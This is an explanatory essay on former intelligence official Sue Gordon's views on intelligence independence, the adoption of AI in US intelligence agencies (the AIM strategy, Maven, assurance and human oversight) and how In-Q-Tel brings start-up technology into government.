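# Sue Gordon on AI, intelligence agencies and US technology competition

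## Sue Gordon's career and the case for independent intelligence

Susan M. "Sue" Gordon is an American former intelligence officer who held the second-ranking post in US intelligence, Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence, from August 2017 to August 2019. She took a zoology degree at Duke University and joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1980. Biographies differ on whether she spent 27 or 29 years there. She reached senior positions in all four of the agency's directorates (operations, analysis, science and technology, and support), and in 1998 she drove the creation of In-Q-Tel, the non-profit investor through which the CIA gets technology from start-ups. From 2015 to 2017 she was deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and makes maps, according to *Sue Gordon*, a biography from CSET, the Georgetown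 University research centre where she was a fellow.

The CIA and the NGA both belong to the intelligence community, the group of US agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, which had 17 members in Gordon's time. After the September 11 attacks, Congress decided that these agencies needed a common head, and in 2004 it created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The director leads the community and is the president's principal adviser on intelligence. The director's staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), coordinates the agencies, and many of its people are on loan from them.

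### Work since 2019

Gordon now divides her time among company boards, consulting and universities, including an advisory post at Harvard's Belfer Center. Since July 2025 she has also co-hosted a weekly podcast on security news, Understandable Insights (2025), with a former Marine turned entrepreneur. One episode covers the public friction between intelligence and policy at the congressional hearings on the agencies' annual threat assessment.

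Several of the companies Gordon has worked with sell the kind of technology that she urges agencies to buy. CACI, a large defence and intelligence contractor, appointed her to its board in April 2020. As of July 2026, according to *Sue Gordon*, a biography kept by the security-software company DTEX, she was also a director of BlackSky (satellite imagery), SecurityScorecard (ratings of companies' defences against hackers) and BCore. She has sat since 2021 on the board of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, and is now its vice chair. MITRE's *Susan Gordon* lists further, undated roles: a board seat at the contractor Avantus Federal, consulting for Microsoft, and advisory work for Primer (AI that analyses text), Rebellion Defense (military software) and ColdQuanta (quantum technology). The investment firm Insight Partners also lists her, in *Sue Gordon*.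 The Cipher Brief's *The Hon. Susan M. Gordon* records that at some point after leaving office she also held a seat on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology.

Gordon set up In-Q-Tel more than twenty years before she joined CACI's board, and she argued for partnership with private companies while still in office, so her board seats don't necessarily explain her opinions. Her interests matter more on narrower questions, such as how fast an agency should buy or whether it should build a tool instead of buying one. A director of BlackSky or CACI stands to gain from one answer to those questions, so Gordon's word alone isn't enough to settle them.

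### What intelligence is for

Gordon has defined intelligence in much the same words for years. On *Technology and Security*, an Australian podcast from the United States Studies Centre, she said its tasks are to know the truth, to see beyond the horizon, and to let leaders act before events dictate what they do. She thinks this mission has not changed since 1947, when the National Security Act set up the modern agencies, but that nobody would design them the same way today.

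Gordon qualifies the word "truth". She said in the same interview that intelligence is inductive. Officers reason from fragments to possibilities, and they can be wrong. In the Pacific Council's *The Intelligence Community is Vital in Age of Cyber Threats* (2018), she compared the work to a jigsaw puzzle with a quarter of the pieces, no picture to follow and a president who needs an answer in five minutes. In her account, the result differs from opinion because analysis is a craft with standards. One standard is that analysts must tell policymakers how confident they are, which Gordon called the biggest lesson of the agencies' mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons.

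Her advice about technology rests on the premise that three conditions have changed those tasks. C4ISRNET's *3 challenges facing the national security community in the information age* (June 2019) reports her list of them: ubiquitous technology, almost perfect digital connectedness and abundant data. If everyone can get a technology, knowing that a rival has it is worth less than knowing whether the rival can use it. Connectedness lets an adversary reach across any distance or border. Because data is abundant, the agencies have lost their near-monopoly on it, and many outsiders look at the same data and draw their own conclusions. Gordon says intelligence officers used to be "hunters" for scarce information and are now "gatherers". Secrets stolen by well-placed agents are no longer enough, and officers must also infer a rival's intent from data.

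Gordon has given two answers to the question of what provides an advantage when everyone has the data and the tools. According to Nextgov's *Spy Agencies Must Work Through AI's Ethical Issues, Former Leader Says* (2019), she told a Georgetown conference in September 2019 that the countries able to act on information fastest would come out on top. A few months earlier, on the LBJ School's podcast *Policy on Purpose*, she had said that critical thinking will dominate once technology becomes a commodity. These advantages differ, because speed is a reason to hand work to machines, while critical thinking takes a person some time.

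The premise is also easy to overstate. Gordon warmly approves of the US decision to publish what it knew of Vladimir Putin's intentions before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because it won allies' trust and got ahead of Russia's own version of events. But the disclosure worked because Washington knew something others did not. Commercial satellites could show troops near a border but not what Putin had decided. Secrets therefore still confer an advantage, and Gordon's claim is defensible only in its modest form, that secrets alone are no longer enough.

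### The departure of August 2019

Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence and Gordon's superior, submitted his resignation on 28 July 2019, effective 15 August. Coats had clashed publicly with President Donald Trump more than once. Trump chose John Ratcliffe, a Republican congressman from Texas, to succeed him and told reporters that the agencies had "run amok" and needed someone to rein them in. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump picks new acting national intelligence director; deputy also steps aside* (2019) reported that Ratcliffe withdrew after five days amid criticism of his thin experience in intelligence.

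The law seemed to require Gordon to act as director in the meantime. Under the U.S. Code, the principal deputy "shall act for" the director when the director is absent or the post is vacant. Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, argued that the statute left Trump no choice, and that bypassing Gordon would be evidence that he intended to politicise the agencies.

Meanwhile, White House officials were reviewing whether Trump could legally go outside the line of succession. According to unnamed officials in CNN's *Top intel official interrupted meeting to urge his deputy to resign* (2019), this was because Trump preferred a political loyalist in the acting post and believed Gordon was too close to Coats and to John Brennan, a former CIA director whom Trump had often attacked. Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, repeated the charge about Brennan on Twitter.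 In public, Trump said "I like Sue Gordon" and that she was under consideration, although NPR's *Trump Names New Acting Director of National Intelligence* (2019) cited a New York Times report that he had barred her from at least one Oval Office briefing.

On 8 August, according to CNN's sources, Coats interrupted a meeting Gordon was holding on election security and asked for her resignation. Her formal letter, which appears in Intelligence Community News' *Susan Gordon resigns as PDDNI* (2019), is courteous and gives no grievance. In a handwritten note that went with it, she told Trump more plainly that she was resigning as "an act of respect & patriotism, not preference", and added, "You should have your team." Trump praised her on Twitter that evening. Less than an hour later, according to VOA (2019), he named Joseph Maguire, a retired admiral who ran the National Counterterrorism Center,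 as acting director.

Justice Department lawyers had advised that Trump could make this choice, and they set out their reasoning that November in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Designating an Acting Director of National Intelligence* (2019). The Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 allows a president to fill a vacancy temporarily with another Senate-confirmed official or with a senior employee of the same agency. The lawyers argued that a statute naming a particular deputy adds to these options and does not replace them unless Congress makes clear that it should, as it did for the Department of Homeland Security. Courts had accepted this reasoning for other offices. Schiff's argument from the word "shall" was therefore weaker than it looked, though the lawyers worked for the president, and Gordon's resignation meant that nobody had to bring the question before a judge.

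The reported reasons for ruling out Gordon matter more than the legal question. Presidents do choose their senior officials, as Gordon's note conceded, and Maguire was not an obvious partisan. One intelligence official told CNN that he was well respected and that no mass exodus would follow. But if the unnamed officials described the decision accurately, the White House ruled out a career officer because of the people she knew and because it wanted someone more loyal. None of the reported objections concerned the quality of her work.

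### The argument for inconvenient information

Gordon set out her view of independence in 2018, well before she lost her job, when she told the Pacific Council that gathering information is independent of what policymakers decide to do about it. She still hoped intelligence would be "relevant to policy making", and she did not argue that presidents should defer to it. She said officers do not mind when a president questions an assessment, because questioning is part of the process.

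She put the case more sharply in August 2025, in an interview with Nawaz and Sagalyn for the PBS NewsHour segment *What Gabbard's ODNI cuts mean for U.S. intelligence agencies*. Intelligence, she said, is "almost always inconvenient". She recalled that an earlier president complained during a briefing that she had just stolen some of his "decision space". If the agencies find that Russia has no intention of seeking peace in Ukraine, or that Iran is not about to build a nuclear weapon, the president can still adopt any policy he likes. But the finding is worth having only because it does not depend on his preferences, and it loses that value if he has it reshaped to fit his policy.

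This argument is stronger because it rests on the president's interest. It requires the agencies' craft to be sound, but they need not always be right or deserve autonomy for their own sake. A president who distrusts an assessment cannot easily tell an unwelcome fact from an analyst's bias, and a badly run service that nobody may challenge would go on being wrong. Gordon's safeguard is to bring as many views as possible into the assessment before it reaches the policymaker, which helps only if people with minority views feel able to speak.

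A prediction Gordon made weeks after leaving office complicates the case for independent intelligence. She said in Breaking Defense's *IC Must Embrace Public Data to Use AI Effectively* (2019) that there would be no "hard barriers between intelligence, policy and operations" in future. She was talking about the flow of data, and wanted departments such as State to ask for the information they need instead of accepting what they get. Agencies can share data freely and still keep their conclusions separate. But a policymaker who helps decide what analysts collect already has some influence over what they find, and Gordon has not said where that influence should stop.

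### The cuts to ODNI

The PBS interview came a day after the Trump administration announced that it would cut ODNI's staff by 40 per cent, which it said would save more than $700 million a year. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said that ODNI had become "bloated and inefficient" over twenty years, and that the wider intelligence community was full of abuses of power, leaks of classified material and "politicized weaponization of intelligence". She presented the cuts as a return to the core mission of giving the president objective, unbiased intelligence. Her main example of bias was the agencies' assessment, which she called false, that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump win.

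Gordon found "some good", "some bad" and "some dangerous" in the plan. She largely agreed about the bloat, and thought any staff organisation of that age deserved a review. But she objected that nobody had said what the smaller ODNI would do. The office began by setting policy and overseeing the agencies, then worked on combining their analysis, and in Gordon's time used the budget to push them to focus on AI and China. Without a choice among such missions, a 40 per cent cut is arbitrary. Gabbard's goal of "objective and unbiased intelligence" does not settle that choice, because every director would endorse it and it does not show which posts are surplus.

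Gordon did not address the charge about leaks. The cuts look like a poor way to stop them, however, because Gabbard's complaint was about the whole intelligence community, and most of its people work outside ODNI.

The real disagreement between the two is about politicisation. Gordon called the accusation completely inconsistent with her thirty-odd years of experience, but she was an insider whom Trump had pushed out, so her word cannot settle much. Her other evidence is better. Ratcliffe, by then Trump's CIA director, had ordered a review of the 2016 assessment. It found some faults in method but, as Gordon described it, upheld the conclusion that Russia meant to influence the election. A Senate committee whose members included Marco Rubio had also endorsed the assessment. Yet Gabbard was attacking a more specific claim, that Russia wanted Trump to win. Gordon has much the stronger case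 on interference, but her reply left the dispute about Russia's motive open.

Even if Gabbard was right about 2016, the cure for biased analysis would be better review. Removing officers over it teaches the rest which conclusions are dangerous, which was Gordon's worry when she said that the administration risked making politicisation worse. Events in 2026 have strengthened that worry. In *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the acting director, Bill Pulte, removed roughly 50 career and political staff within days in June. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, took Pulte's appointment as a sign that ODNI might be taking on a more political function. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argued that firings and the withdrawal of security clearances were teaching officers to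 keep quiet. Pulte said "we right sized the ODNI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Jay Clayton to take over as DNI on Monday* (2026). Curlee's charge is hard to prove or disprove because outsiders cannot tell an assessment softened out of fear from an honest one.

### A spy chief in charge of AI policy

Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, is a former federal prosecutor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The Senate confirmed him 51 to 47, on party lines, and he took office on 3 August 2026. Two months later, Trump also chose him to lead a White House "Super Intelligence Force" that would coordinate the government's engagement with AI, according to Duster (2026) in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Clayton remained Director of National Intelligence, and the new role put him in charge of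 broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

The appointment gives one official the jobs of both informing policy and making it. For example, intelligence agencies assess how far Chinese AI laboratories trail American ones, and the answer affects how tightly Washington can control its own AI companies. Clayton is responsible for that assessment as director, and for a policy it could support or undermine as head of the task force. An analyst whose findings undermine the policy must now report them to the person in charge of it.

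The arrangement has some merit, because an official who sees the classified evidence on foreign AI programmes should make better-informed policy than one who does not, and the foreign threat and the domestic industry are hard to separate in AI. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton has had mostly positive reviews in Washington so far for using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. Those reviews are of his policymaking, and he will be tested as intelligence chief when the agencies have findings to report that undercut his AI policy.

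## What AI should do inside intelligence agencies

### Machine learning at the NGA

When Gordon became deputy director of the NGA in 2015, the agency already had more images than its staff could look at, and analysts can't report what they haven't noticed. The director, Robert Cardillo, had started out as an imagery analyst. Federal News Network quotes him as saying that in those days only humans examined images, and any they didn't examine went into a library in case someone wanted them later. By the time Cardillo said this, one company, Planet Labs, was taking 1.5 million satellite pictures a day.

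In NGA's *Small Satellites Big Data*, a speech from August 2017, Cardillo said the agency would need eight million analysts to examine by hand all the imagery that would arrive over the next 20 years. (Federal News Network gives the figure as six million.) The estimate assumes that a person must look at every picture. Cardillo used it to show that this could not go on, not as a forecast. A few months earlier, Cardillo (2017) had told Congress that technology could automate 75 per cent or more of the rote work his staff did by hand and free them for harder questions.

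Machines are well suited to searching images for known objects. People first label the objects in many images, and a program uses those labels to train a model, in effect a set of statistical rules for telling objects apart. The agency then runs new images through the model, which returns "detections", places that probably contain an object it was trained to find. Frank Whitworth, a later NGA director, described this process in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. Analysts study the detections and can skip the rest, so they may never see what the model misses.

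Cardillo's best example was a tool called Beachfront, which used Planet's images to trace the coastline of a river delta on the border of India and Bangladesh in less than six minutes. An analyst would have needed five hours. Coastlines are an easy case, though, because anyone can check the result by laying it over the image.

Gordon agreed that people could not sort so much data by hand, but in *Speed, Transparency and the Future of the NGA*, a 2016 interview with Penn-Hall, she was more interested in what commercial imagery could add. The NGA was used to information produced for it to meet priorities it already knew. Commercial satellites collect many images that nobody ordered, so analysts can ask questions that nobody had in mind when the images were taken. In *Deputy Director* (2016), a speech to users of Esri's mapping software, she asked for tools that would use "the bigness of data"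 to find patterns no single image shows.

The agency acted on this. Route Fifty's *How NGA is adapting to geodata's brave new world* (2016) describes a project called GEOINT Pathfinder, in which analysts worked in unclassified offices in 90-day sprints to see whether they could answer intelligence questions using only open data and commercial software. In June 2017 the NGA paid $14 million for another year of Planet's imagery. Cardillo also proposed giving companies access to the agency's decades of labelled images in exchange for the use of any algorithms the companies built with them. According to Breaking Defense, Gordon later credited Cardillo with showing the other agencies that "AI could work". The credit seems fair, since most of the public targets and tools were his.

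### The AIM strategy

Gordon took the idea with her to ODNI. C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* reports that in August 2018 she named the need for machines as partners in producing intelligence as one of the two most existential problems facing the agencies. ODNI published the strategy on 16 January 2019 as *The AIM Initiative*, where AIM stands for "Augmenting Intelligence using Machines".

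ODNI's argument starts from Cardillo's figure of eight million analysts. ODNI wrote that data are growing exponentially but the workforce that interprets them is not. Russia and China are investing heavily in AI, including AI that can blind or deceive the agencies. Private companies invest far more in AI than the government does. ODNI concluded that the agencies should adopt what companies already make and spend their own research money in areas where companies have little reason to invest.

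The order of spending followed from that reasoning. The immediate task was to build a digital foundation of shared computing power, data in standard formats, training sets for every kind of intelligence, and better knowledge of foreign AI. In the short term, the agencies would adopt commercial and open-source "narrow" AI, which does one task, such as recognising faces or translating, with one kind of data. At an AIM Center, experts from the agencies and industry would build prototypes.

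In the medium term, ODNI would invest in multimodal AI, which relates different kinds of data, such as intercepted audio and video, and in AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it. The long-term goal was sensemaking, which means working out what a body of information signifies rather than finding a known item in it. For that, ODNI wanted basic research into how machines could represent goals and intent. It did not expect existing and planned public and private investment combined to be enough.

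ODNI wrote that agencies must work on assurance in parallel with the AI systems themselves, because fooling an algorithm takes much less effort than developing one. Yet its timetable had agencies adopting commercial products in the short term and paying for most of the assurance later. ODNI acknowledged that tiny changes to an image can mislead a classifier, and that a model becomes less accurate as the world changes from the data it was trained on. Very little theory predicts when such systems will fail, which ODNI called unacceptable for national security.

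The strategy makes training sets and trained models the property of the whole community instead of the agency that produced them. An agency that cannot share its data should share the model trained on it. Secrecy rules still apply, but agencies must not use them as an excuse for not sharing. Sharing a model is less safe than it sounds, because the model can reveal something about its training data.

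The workforce plan required everyone to understand how AI fits into their work, but not to write code. ODNI proposed to recruit students before industry could compete for them, by paying for their education in return for service. It also wanted to exchange staff with companies and let experts do useful work while they waited for a security clearance.

Little of the strategy is in Gordon's own words. She signed one of the two forewords, and ODNI printed her slogan twice: "If it is knowable, and it is important, then we know it." The slogan is hard to reconcile with her description of analysts as people who reason from fragments and can be wrong. The body of the strategy is more careful. ODNI was considering full automation only for well-defined processes, with machines assisting human experts elsewhere. Gordon went further in Nextgov's *Spy Agencies Turn to AI to Stay Ahead of Adversaries*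 (2019), where she said machines would have to be part of "all our processes". The strategy made the holder of her post its executive sponsor, alongside a committee of the agencies' deputies, but she left that post seven months after the strategy was published.

### The Georgetown speech

Gordon gave a fuller account of what machines can and cannot do in her September 2019 speech at Georgetown. She began by saying that AI could already find objects in images and identify voices in recordings, Breaking Defense reported, and that agencies were just starting to use it to protect their networks. In each case, AI was finding things that analysts already cared about and understood.

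Gordon did not think AI could judge which changes matter. Suppose a model correctly counts forty more lorries at a foreign base than it did last week. Whether the army is preparing an attack or an exercise depends on what its commanders intend, and a model that has only learned to recognise lorries cannot tell.

She therefore wanted government to fund sensemaking and assurance, which she said companies neglect. ODNI used similar reasoning in the AIM strategy, naming assurance and learning from very few examples as areas where companies have little incentive to invest. A retailer can learn from millions of sales, so it has little need for methods that work with three photographs of a new missile, which may be all an agency has.

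The case for assurance rests on the consequences of a mistake. If a streaming service recommends a bad film, the viewer picks another, and the service learns from the choice. In intelligence work, a wrong target may be a family in a car, and nobody may ever report the error. Even an accurate detector's alerts can be mostly false when targets are rare, as an illustration (not Gordon's) shows. A detector flags 99 per cent of real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99 per cent of other objects (its specificity). If it scans 1,000,000 objects, of which 100 are targets, it flags 99 of the targets and 9,999 of the other objects. About 1 per cent of its 10,098 alerts are right.

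Such a detector is an excellent filter, since it cuts the material analysts must check by 99 per cent and misses only one target, but it is useless as a basis for opening fire. For half of its alerts to be right, its specificity would have to rise to about 99.99 per cent. A second, equally good sensor that checked the first one's alerts could achieve much the same, provided the two did not make the same mistakes, though a well-made decoy might fool both. An agency that buys a "99 per cent accurate" product knows very little about how useful it will be until it knows how rare the targets are and how well the product works against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

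Gordon also expected events to move too fast for a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each decision before the system acts. She said systems must therefore be explainable and agencies must protect them from interference. The need for protection is clear, but explanations are of little use while the system is acting, because someone with no time to approve a decision has no time to read the reasons for it either. They are more useful beforehand, when they help testers catch a model that picks out the right tanks for the wrong reasons, and afterwards, when they help investigators. While the system is acting, the outcome depends on how well it was built, so ODNI came closer to what is needed when it asked that systems making life-critical decisions offer "some degree of proof of correctness" as well as transparency.

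The last part of the speech concerned open-source intelligence, which draws on public or commercially sold information. "We cannot have the world knowing more than we know," Gordon said, according to Nextgov. She objected to the practice of letting whoever collects data decide how others may use it, and to the high cost of combining data streams. Because agencies find unclassified information so hard to use, she suggested that they consider an independent centre for it outside the agencies. She also wanted them to weigh privacy and civil liberties at every stage of building AI systems, since people would have to trust the agencies with far more data about their lives.

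Advising agencies to trust public data is of limited use, because ten posts may repeat one rumour and a rival can plant a forged video. Gordon raised this problem in her 2016 speech. She observed that people expect data from the government to be valid, and asked how the NGA could assign "some probability of correctness" to data it had not produced. She called this "data assurance" and left it as a challenge to her audience. Assurance is a better goal than trust, because an agency can safely use a doubtful source if it knows how likely the source is to be wrong.

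### How agencies use AI in 2025 and 2026

The NGA still works much as Gordon described. Its main image-recognition system, Maven, began as a Pentagon project in 2017, and the agency took over the imagery side in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Maven had 20,000 users by May 2025. In Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), Whitworth said that a 20-person army targeting cell, using Maven and a related system from the software company Palantir, had matched or beaten a celebrated 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison was about efficiency and doesn't show how many of the targets were right. The agency also still faces a flood of data. The current director, Bredenkamp, expects the volume to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to the testimony to Congress in *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* (2026).

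The CIA has begun to use AI for work that Gordon reserved for people. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and has since used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. AI "coworkers" will help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks on their own.

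Ellis insisted that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with the plan to have it draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an assessment and the part a busy president is most likely to read. An analyst who edits such a draft starts from the software's interpretation of the evidence.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, mainly uses AI in a way that is closer to Gordon's picture. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, wants AI to sort collected data and get "to the nuggets" sooner. But the NSA also wants the most capable models. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) summarises a report, based on anonymous sources, that about six engineers from the AI company Anthropic were working at the agency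 to put the company's restricted Mythos model to use.

These uses show that part of what Gordon and ODNI believed in 2019 is out of date. ODNI wrote then that every existing application of AI was narrow, and it looked to government research to move AI on to sensemaking. Commercial laboratories have since built general models that can process documents and images together and produce reasoned interpretations of them. The models do this imperfectly, and outsiders cannot check how well they do it with secret material. But companies have worked on the problem, so Gordon's case for public money is now much stronger for assurance than for sensemaking.

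Assurance of AI models has advanced more slowly than their use. The NGA set up an accreditation scheme to assess the accuracy, reliability and security of image-recognition models, with a standard "model card" for each one. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), the agency had accredited two models by May 2025, when Maven was already running through more than 35 military software tools. Several tools may share a model, so the two numbers don't measure the gap exactly. In the speech MeriTalk covered, Whitworth nevertheless announced that the agency's AI had entered an "unchained phase".

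The NSA published security guidance for AI-driven automation in May 2026, and under an executive order of that June it is helping to create classified tests to determine when an AI model has become dangerously good at hacking. Analysts need a different test to judge whether to believe a model's reading of an intercepted call, and there is little public evidence on that question. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NSA finished evaluating the NSA's use of AI in October 2022, but ACLU (2024), a request for government records, noted that they had still not released the evaluation in any form.

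Progress on the rest of the AIM plan is uneven. *AI skills are becoming part of the hiring baseline* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the NGA now treats AI and data skills as part of the job for recruits and existing staff. But buyouts and early retirements have reduced the number of experienced analysts, according to Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis*, and those analysts are the most likely to catch plausible AI errors. The data plan is further behind. In June 2026 the CIA was still promising a "data sprint" to standardise its own data, seven years after ODNI had made standard data an immediate goal for every agency.

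### Accepting risk and keeping a human in the loop

The CIA's director made that promise in Ratcliffe (2026), *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, which is also the frankest official case for moving before assurance is complete. Ratcliffe argued that no approach to new technology is free of risk, so the CIA will "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He has a point, because delay is also risky if rivals adopt the tools first, and officers find out what a tool does badly by using it. Gordon also wanted speed, so the two differ mainly in emphasis.

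Ratcliffe's method works where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly, as with a clumsy draft or a misdrawn coastline. But someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected, and a wrong judgment about a rival's intentions can go unnoticed for a long time. The assessment of Iraq's weapons, for example, was found to be wrong only after the invasion.

Officials at all three agencies say that people will stay in charge. Ratcliffe says that "only people can decide which path to follow". Michele Bredenkamp, the NGA's director, promises humans in the loop "on decisions that matter the most" in Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026) and, much as Gordon did, leaves it to people to decide what the data mean. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in August 2026 that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check"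 what the models produce. But in ExecutiveGov's account, Kosiba was talking about compliance with the law, and a reviewer can establish that a search was lawful without learning whether its result is true.

The value of a human check also depends on the time allowed for it. According to Whitworth, army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. At that pace, the cell would need ten hours to get through the 10,098 alerts in the illustration above, nearly all of which are false alarms.

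Gordon's prediction about the human in the loop is already becoming policy in military targeting. Insurance Journal (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon's revised principles from June 2026 would let AI initiate action while a human monitors it, whereas until now a human has initiated it. President Trump's AI memo for the national security agencies does not specify how much human involvement they must keep. A person who only monitors has to spot a mistake before the system completes it, so before the Pentagon lets a system act first, it should know how often that system errs, both in exercises and when someone is trying to deceive it.

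## How government should get technology from private companies

### How In-Q-Tel works

The AIM strategy directed agencies to adopt what companies already make, but in the late 1990s the CIA often had no practical way to buy it. The agency's purchasing rules suited large defence contractors, and Gordon told German (2025) in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* that Silicon Valley companies "couldn't find their way" in. A start-up that has to make its payroll next month can't wait years for a decision as a big contractor can.

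The CIA created In-Q-Tel in February 1999 with $28 million, according to IT World Canada. Gordon helped create it and insisted on the "Q", after the gadget-maker in the James Bond films. The CIA's history, *In-Q-Tel*, traces the concept to other officials, Ruth David and Joanne Isham, and names Norm Augustine as the founder.

The process starts inside the CIA, where an interface centre asks staff what they need and compiles their answers into a single unclassified list of problems. AFCEA reports that the CIA had never before made such a list of its information-technology problems. In-Q-Tel then looks for companies that might solve the problems. It now examines about 1,000 companies a year, cold-calling many of them, and its technical staff question the promising ones closely. One chief executive recalled "a bunch of PhDs" in the office for two or three months.

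Before it invests, In-Q-Tel checks with the interface centre that the product matches a problem on the list. It can buy a share of the company or pay for a specific change to the product. For example, if the CIA needs an antenna half the size, In-Q-Tel can pay to have it shrunk. Government users then try the product in a pilot, and their agency decides whether to buy it.

A pilot project can also help a company fix its product. Altaeros, one of In-Q-Tel's companies, built an uncrewed blimp that carries a communications antenna. The blimp ripped apart during a demonstration flight for the customer, an agency that In-Q-Tel will not name. The agency suggested stronger fabric from one of the military's own suppliers, Altaeros bought it, and the blimp worked.

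Many people inside the CIA hated the idea of In-Q-Tel. Gordon told the United States Studies Centre in 2023 that handing the agency's hardest problems to an organisation it didn't control was "anathema", and that staff feared bad technology would get in. She answered that the agency usually needs to hide how it uses a technology rather than the technology itself, and it kept control of that use. It could also decline to buy the technology.

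This is a good answer for a camera or a mapping program, but it is incomplete. Even an unclassified list of problems gives a careful reader some idea of what the CIA cannot yet do. The answer also assumes that the buyer alone controls how the product is used, whereas the maker of an AI model trains it, updates it and may attach conditions to its use.

### Results and criticisms

Congress ordered an independent review of In-Q-Tel early on. The CIA chose Business Executives for National Security to conduct it, and the group's 30-person panel reported in June 2001. It recommended keeping the programme, which then received about $30 million a year, according to Buyouts' *In-Q-Tel VC Gets Vote Of Confidence*. The panel counted three pilots in the two years since In-Q-Tel signed its charter.

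Deborah Lee James, an executive of the group, said in Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001) that a dollar invested through In-Q-Tel produced $2.15 in value, compared with one dollar in ordinary contracting, because other investors paid for part of the work. The ratio measures how much development the CIA got for its money, but not whether the agency used any of it. In-Q-Tel was doing its part, but the panel found problems at the CIA. The agency had not clearly stated its needs to In-Q-Tel and had no clear plans for using the products, according to Route Fifty's *Give In-Q-Tel more time, review panel says* (2001).

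In-Q-Tel has since helped launch more than 800 companies, and German estimates from its tax filings that it has invested at least $1.8 billion. It receives around $100 million a year in public money. It has a stake in 32 of the 100 companies in a 2025 index of fast-growing defence start-ups, far more than any other fund, and says that private investors put in about $40 for each dollar it invests. These figures are some evidence that In-Q-Tel chooses well, but strong companies might have found other backers anyway. The figures also don't measure "pilots and adoptions", which Steve Bowsher, its chief executive, says are the goal.

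Individual cases are more persuasive. In-Q-Tel invested in Keyhole, a mapping company, in 2003. It says the NGA's predecessor was using Keyhole's software within weeks to support troops in Iraq. Google later bought Keyhole and turned its product into Google Earth. Another company, Bounce Imaging, makes a ball covered in cameras that soldiers throw into a room before they enter it. Its chief executive says the company had about $1 million a year in business before In-Q-Tel invested in 2018, and that in 2025 it expected $15 million and close to 1,000 systems in the Defense Department. It is a good case for public money because its market is too small to interest most venture capitalists.

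Journalists have criticised In-Q-Tel for working outside the normal procurement rules, for paying its chief executive $2 million, and for backing a few companies with ties to members of its own board. Gordon replied that the head of Northrop Grumman earns far more and that critics ignore "what exists because of it". That comparison makes the pay look modest, but In-Q-Tel is a non-profit with fewer than 200 employees. Good results also do not rule out a conflict of interest on the board, because a board member can profit from an investment even when the product works. Some investments are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a better company lost out.

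Pilots that don't lead to purchases are a bigger problem for Gordon's argument. In 2025, 24 years after the panel's report, a Senate committee approved a bill to create a fund for agencies to buy and integrate emerging technologies that had already proved effective, according to ExecutiveGov. Agencies would have little need for such a fund if successful pilots regularly led to purchases.

Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026) reports that In-Q-Tel will make fewer, larger investments in areas such as autonomous systems, and that about a dozen of its roughly 180 staff have left. Larger investments may help bring more products into use, but they could leave less money for companies like Bounce. In March 2026, Gordon discussed on her podcast a proposal to put In-Q-Tel under ODNI, according to *Explore every episode of the podcast Understandable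 Insights*. ODNI could represent all the agencies' needs, but it is further than the CIA from the officers who use the products.

### Fast followers and the problem of use

In her September 2019 speech at Georgetown, Gordon said that government trailed companies in most fields of AI and probably would continue to. According to Nextgov, she said agencies should therefore become "fast followers", adopting technology soon after others develop it, and should reform procurement so that they can. The House Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027 moves in this direction by significantly increasing funding for access to frontier AI models, the most capable ones, ExecutiveGov reported.

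Iranga Kahangama, then a Homeland Security official, said on a 2024 panel with Gordon, published by The Cipher Brief, that government has little say over technology when it follows private companies. Earlier security technologies, such as nuclear weapons and the internet, began in government, but private companies own and run AI, so officials are more often reacting to it. Gordon said that nobody can opt out of AI, but she doubted that companies should develop it without government. She thought that neither side was ready to work with the other, because officials were not open enough and companies did not feel responsible enough for security.

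By 2023 Gordon had concluded that the United States had a problem with using technology, not with the technology itself. She told the United States Studies Centre that government still needed to pay for some long-term research, but that the main difficulty was getting good products into use. One reason is that budgets fund capabilities, which can take ten years without anyone having failed. Gordon would rather fund outcomes with deadlines. Vendors, meanwhile, earn money by selling, so they describe their products rather than what those products would change. She had just been to a cybersecurity conference with 3,500 companies and wondered how any leader could choose among them.

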